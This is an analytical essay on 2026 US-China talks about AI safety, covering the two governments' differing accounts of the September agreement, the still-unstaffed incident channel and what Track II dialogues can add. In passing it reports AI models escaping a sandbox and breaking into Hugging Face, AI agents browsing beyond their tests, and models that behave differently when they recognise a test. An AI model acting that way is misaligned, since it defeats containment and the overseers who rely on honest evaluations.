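Official talks on AI resumed under President Trump. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke more narrowly of a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors.

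Diplomats and science officials had shaped the 2024 talks. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, trade negotiators would now do most of the coordinating because they already met often and had a fairly stable channel. The AI talks would therefore probably lean towards trade questions such as export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander instead advised both governments to send senior officials with technical experts and to keep export controls off the agenda.

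Bessent led the American side in the US-China dialogue on AI safety. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the planned meeting as the first official talks of Trump's second term solely on AI. The Chinese commerce ministry presented it as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate, but the Chinese one suggests that AI safety had become part of the trade agenda.

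Trade negotiators speak every few weeks, so they can agree on a procedure faster than diplomats who have to arrange a special meeting. But a trade dispute could also end the AI talks. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### Two versions of the September agreement

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Bessent wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". After the visit, each government published its own list of results.

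The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table compares the two. It takes the American wording on AI from the quotation in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) and the rest of the American list from the Chinese-language summary in HK01's *習近平訪美 白宮公布特朗普成果清單 重申美中經貿、AI等合作* (2026).

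| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which the leaders agreed to use instead of "artificial intelligence" | "AI", with no mention of a new name |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
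| Incident channel | An agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | An agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Military crisis communication | Not in HK01's summary | The armed forces will conclude a memorandum as soon as possible |
| Nuclear arms control | Trump pressed for talks between the United States, China and Russia | No mention |

The difference over the name is mostly symbolic. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording" but did not adopt it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference could cause a small practical problem in an urgent message, because a Chinese officer who reads about an "SI incident" needs to know that "SI" includes ordinary chatbots. The two governments could solve this with one line in a shared glossary.

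The difference over the date is also minor. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American version but not the Chinese one.

The military memorandum may be more important, because an AI channel run by trade officials may not reach the people who command ships and missiles. CBS News reported that both governments had agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, so its absence from HK01's summary does not mean that Washington disagreed.

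The two versions describe the incident channel in almost the same words, and they leave out the same things. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

### Did unofficial talks produce the channel?

Unofficial experts had proposed something similar in time. Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge called for an AI incidents hotline in 2024, and that September the scientists who met in Venice wanted national authorities to report incidents to each other. But Elmgren and Koh published their detailed design after the May 2026 summit. Officials or their advisers could have heard these ideas at plenty of meetings. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told KPBS about several "very substantive" Track II discussions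 on AI in Shanghai and Beijing over the summer.

But many people propose hotlines, and the idea is obvious for two nuclear powers with a Cold War precedent. Better evidence would be a distinctive feature that the governments copied from an unofficial proposal, such as a duty to report "unexplained" incidents. The published agreement has no such feature. One of Elmgren and Koh's main recommendations was also that the State Department lead on the American side, but Bessent's Treasury took charge instead. This doesn't rule out influence on the general idea, but officials are unlikely to have simply adopted Elmgren and Koh's design.

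Events can explain much of the rest. For MacCarthy and Schonander, the turning point was Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software weaknesses. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Bessent thought that Beijing had had an "epiphany" about the dangers of its own open-source AI, according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026). He is an American negotiator interpreting Chinese thinking, but he describes officials reacting to the technology rather than to a dialogue.

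Some Track II participants also told KPBS that the Trump administration was less engaged with their dialogues than earlier administrations had been. If they are right, the governments agreed on the channel when one of the main routes from unofficial talks into Washington was working poorly. The dialogues could still have influenced Beijing, since Tsinghua's CISS does research for Chinese ministries. The evidence for this case is the weakest of the three. Unofficial experts probably made the idea more familiar and had worked out some of the details officials would need. There is no public evidence that the governments would have failed to agree without them.

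### From Washington to Shenzhen

The September announcement left most of the work undone, because the two leaders had agreed to have a channel before their officials had agreed on how it would work. A week later, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the notification system as something Washington intended to propose.

Experts at a Brookings event on 6 October suggested starting small. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Brookings fellow Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", in which the governments would begin by sharing limited information about a few worrying incidents, including ones already in the news. They could start sooner because they would not first have to negotiate everything that each must disclose, but this would not help either government interpret the other's silence.

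In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China had launched the new dialogue, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Straits Times reported that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

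Making each country responsible for its own models is sensible because the developer's government can often learn the cause of an incident first. This works less well for open models. If criminals in a third country download a Chinese model and use it to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government may know nothing about the attack, and the US government would have to give the first useful warning.

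Relations became more difficult in the days before the leaders met again. On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners, not including China, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) paraphrased a Chinese spokesperson as objecting to "closed, exclusive groupings". The next day the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Global Times (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules.

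Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same day as their summit with Putin. Besides Xi's call for human control of AI, the Chinese account included an agreement to draw up an action plan for the US-China relationship as a whole, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Bessent separately described the understanding on military decisions. In Washington the next day, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

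The three accounts would be easier to rely on if the governments had issued a joint written statement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding on military AI did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The 2026 understanding is much broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also much easier to forget because, unlike the 2024 statement, it is not in writing.

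### Whether the channel works

As of 5 December 2026, there was no public evidence that the incident channel was operating. VOA, citing Reuters, reported on 16 November that it was not yet operational and that the two sides had relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials. AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reported that officials were supposed to settle the details at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, but there is no record in the three accounts of the Shenzhen meeting that they did.

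Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent and He Lifeng can presumably reach each other, which is better than no contact. But in the hypothetical power failure, the company in state A would have had to reach a finance minister in the middle of the night, and that minister's counterpart in state B would then have had to persuade the armed forces to stand down.

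There is also no published definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether it would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. A case from October 2026 shows why the definition matters. Researchers reported that a "fleet" of AI agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent was seeking information from a map app. According to AFP, Tencent's AI division said that some agents had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior" during tests of other companies' models, but that it had found no sign of deliberate targeting. A low threshold would include this case, but one based on serious harm would probably exclude it, even though American officials might have wanted to hear about it from Beijing first.

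It is harder to say whether the promised November exchange took place. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen met the deadline if it counts as the exchange, but neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of the new dialogue. The difference matters because presidents can spend only a few minutes on AI, whereas specialists would need days to agree on contacts, message formats and thresholds.

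Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. By early December their governments were in another economic dispute. American agencies had warned companies that complying with US sanctions or export controls could lead to the seizure of their assets under new Chinese regulations. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The officials who would have to finish the AI channel may also have to deal with this dispute.

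### What unofficial groups can do once officials are talking

Unofficial talks are still useful now that official ones have started, because the governments have raised questions that outside experts could help to answer. These include what counts as an incident, who should answer the phone and what the first message should contain.

An unofficial group could begin with Chan's idea of using public cases. American and Chinese participants could each write the messages they would have wanted their government to send about the Medicare breach and the Tencent agents. They could then compare the messages and see where the recipients misunderstood them. Officials would find this difficult because any message they drafted about a real case could look like an admission of responsibility.

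Outside engineers could also work on technical problems that both countries share. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, suggested at the October event that experts discuss how to build sandboxes that a model cannot escape, and how to test systems that behave differently when they recognise a test. The escape of OpenAI's models in July makes the sandbox problem urgent. Such discussions need limits, because a detailed account of how one sandbox failed could help someone break out of another.

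Participants in unofficial talks can explain each side's position in more detail than official statements do. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, told KPBS that the talks provide "a sort of road map" of how the other side might act and react. The National Committee planned to use whatever the presidents said in September as a starting point for its next meeting. If the trade truce collapses and official contact stops, these groups could continue the work on definitions and procedures.

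Unofficial talks can't commit either government. Even a well-drafted incident message is useless if nobody has orders to send it. Chan considers official talks especially important on the Chinese side, where people know from a "green light from the top" that they may engage. A Chinese engineer with permission to discuss an accident will be more useful than one guessing what is allowed.

Unofficial groups also can't replace political leadership. Kennedy described a vacuum that Track II could not fill, although it could "buy time" and prepare for later engagement. The complaint about weaker engagement from the Trump administration matters for the same reason. In Beran's example, someone in the White House sent ideas to the dialogues to test them and used the replies. Participants cannot do the White House's part themselves, but they could adapt by briefing the Treasury, since their usual contacts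 in the State Department and the Pentagon may no longer be running the talks.

Unofficial talks also cannot settle the disputes over chips and model copying. The Trump administration accuses Chinese companies of "distilling" leading American models, or training their own models on the American models' answers, and has threatened sanctions. Beijing regards American limits on chip sales as an attempt to hold China back. These disputes involve conflicting interests as well as misunderstandings, and a retired official cannot offer to lift a sanction or promise that a company will stop copying. When a Chinese think tank asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. In June the US government restricted foreign access to the model, so the decision was no longer Anthropic's alone.

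MacCarthy and Schonander recommend keeping safety separate from trade disputes. This is good advice but hard to follow when the same negotiators handle both. Bessent has at least tried to separate them in public. In an interview after Shenzhen, he said that competition had nothing to do with the understanding on military AI, while also defending the limits on chips, according to AsiaOne.

### Are the talks worth holding?

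One objection to talks is that they help a rival. In September Trump called fears about AI destroying humanity a "sick conspiracy" meant to give China an advantage in the AI race. At about the same time, Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's calls for restraint as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators also thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead. The same restrictions cannot put both countries ahead, so at least one side's fear must be wrong.

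A narrower version of this objection is more convincing. An American who explains how a laboratory tests for dangerous behaviour may also help a Chinese competitor to improve its models, or reveal what the tests miss. But Jeannette Chu, a former US export-control official in Beijing, argued at an Asia Society event in July that talks also show Americans where China is going with AI and how well it is doing (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She also spoke of understanding Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. That may reassure a sceptical member of Congress, but it gives a Chinese official who reads it good reason to say less at the next meeting.

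Safety talks need not require either side to give anything up. In what Sheehan calls a "parallel" approach, each government explains how it deals with a danger that both recognise, then decides for itself what to adopt. The most persuasive supporter of safety talks may be Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible. He thinks tighter controls would not prevent cooperation on AI safety. But he would also like the talks to put some limits on Chinese AI development, which is what Beijing fears.

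Other critics say the talks produce only words. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China and organised the 2011 cyber games, told the October event that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data for such negotiations. He would rather discuss standards, principles and guidelines. Sheehan likewise hoped only for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition.

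The results so far mostly support the critics. Since the Geneva meeting, the two governments have produced one written sentence on nuclear weapons, an unwritten understanding on military AI and a channel with no known staff. In July MacCarthy and Schonander warned that a crisis management mechanism was more than anyone could reasonably expect from the next phase of talks. The September agreement seemed to prove them wrong, but they will still be right if the governments never put it into practice. In October Sheehan and Chan hoped that the November meeting would lead to a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents. By early December there was no visible sign of either.

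Still, an official dialogue can be useful if it allows other work to begin. It gives Chinese experts permission to take part and gives civil servants in both countries a reason to write procedures. The talks also cost little compared with the damage from even a small military clash. The more serious risk is false confidence, because a government that thinks it has an incident channel may wait for a message that nobody on the other side can send, and lose hours it could have spent trying other contacts.

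Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, worsen or prolong a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price." Unofficial groups can do much of the work of developing these scenarios now. The governments could help at the Miami meeting by naming the two offices that will staff the channel and announcing when they will exchange a first test message. This would require no concession on chips, and outsiders could check it far more easily than another promise of guardrails.
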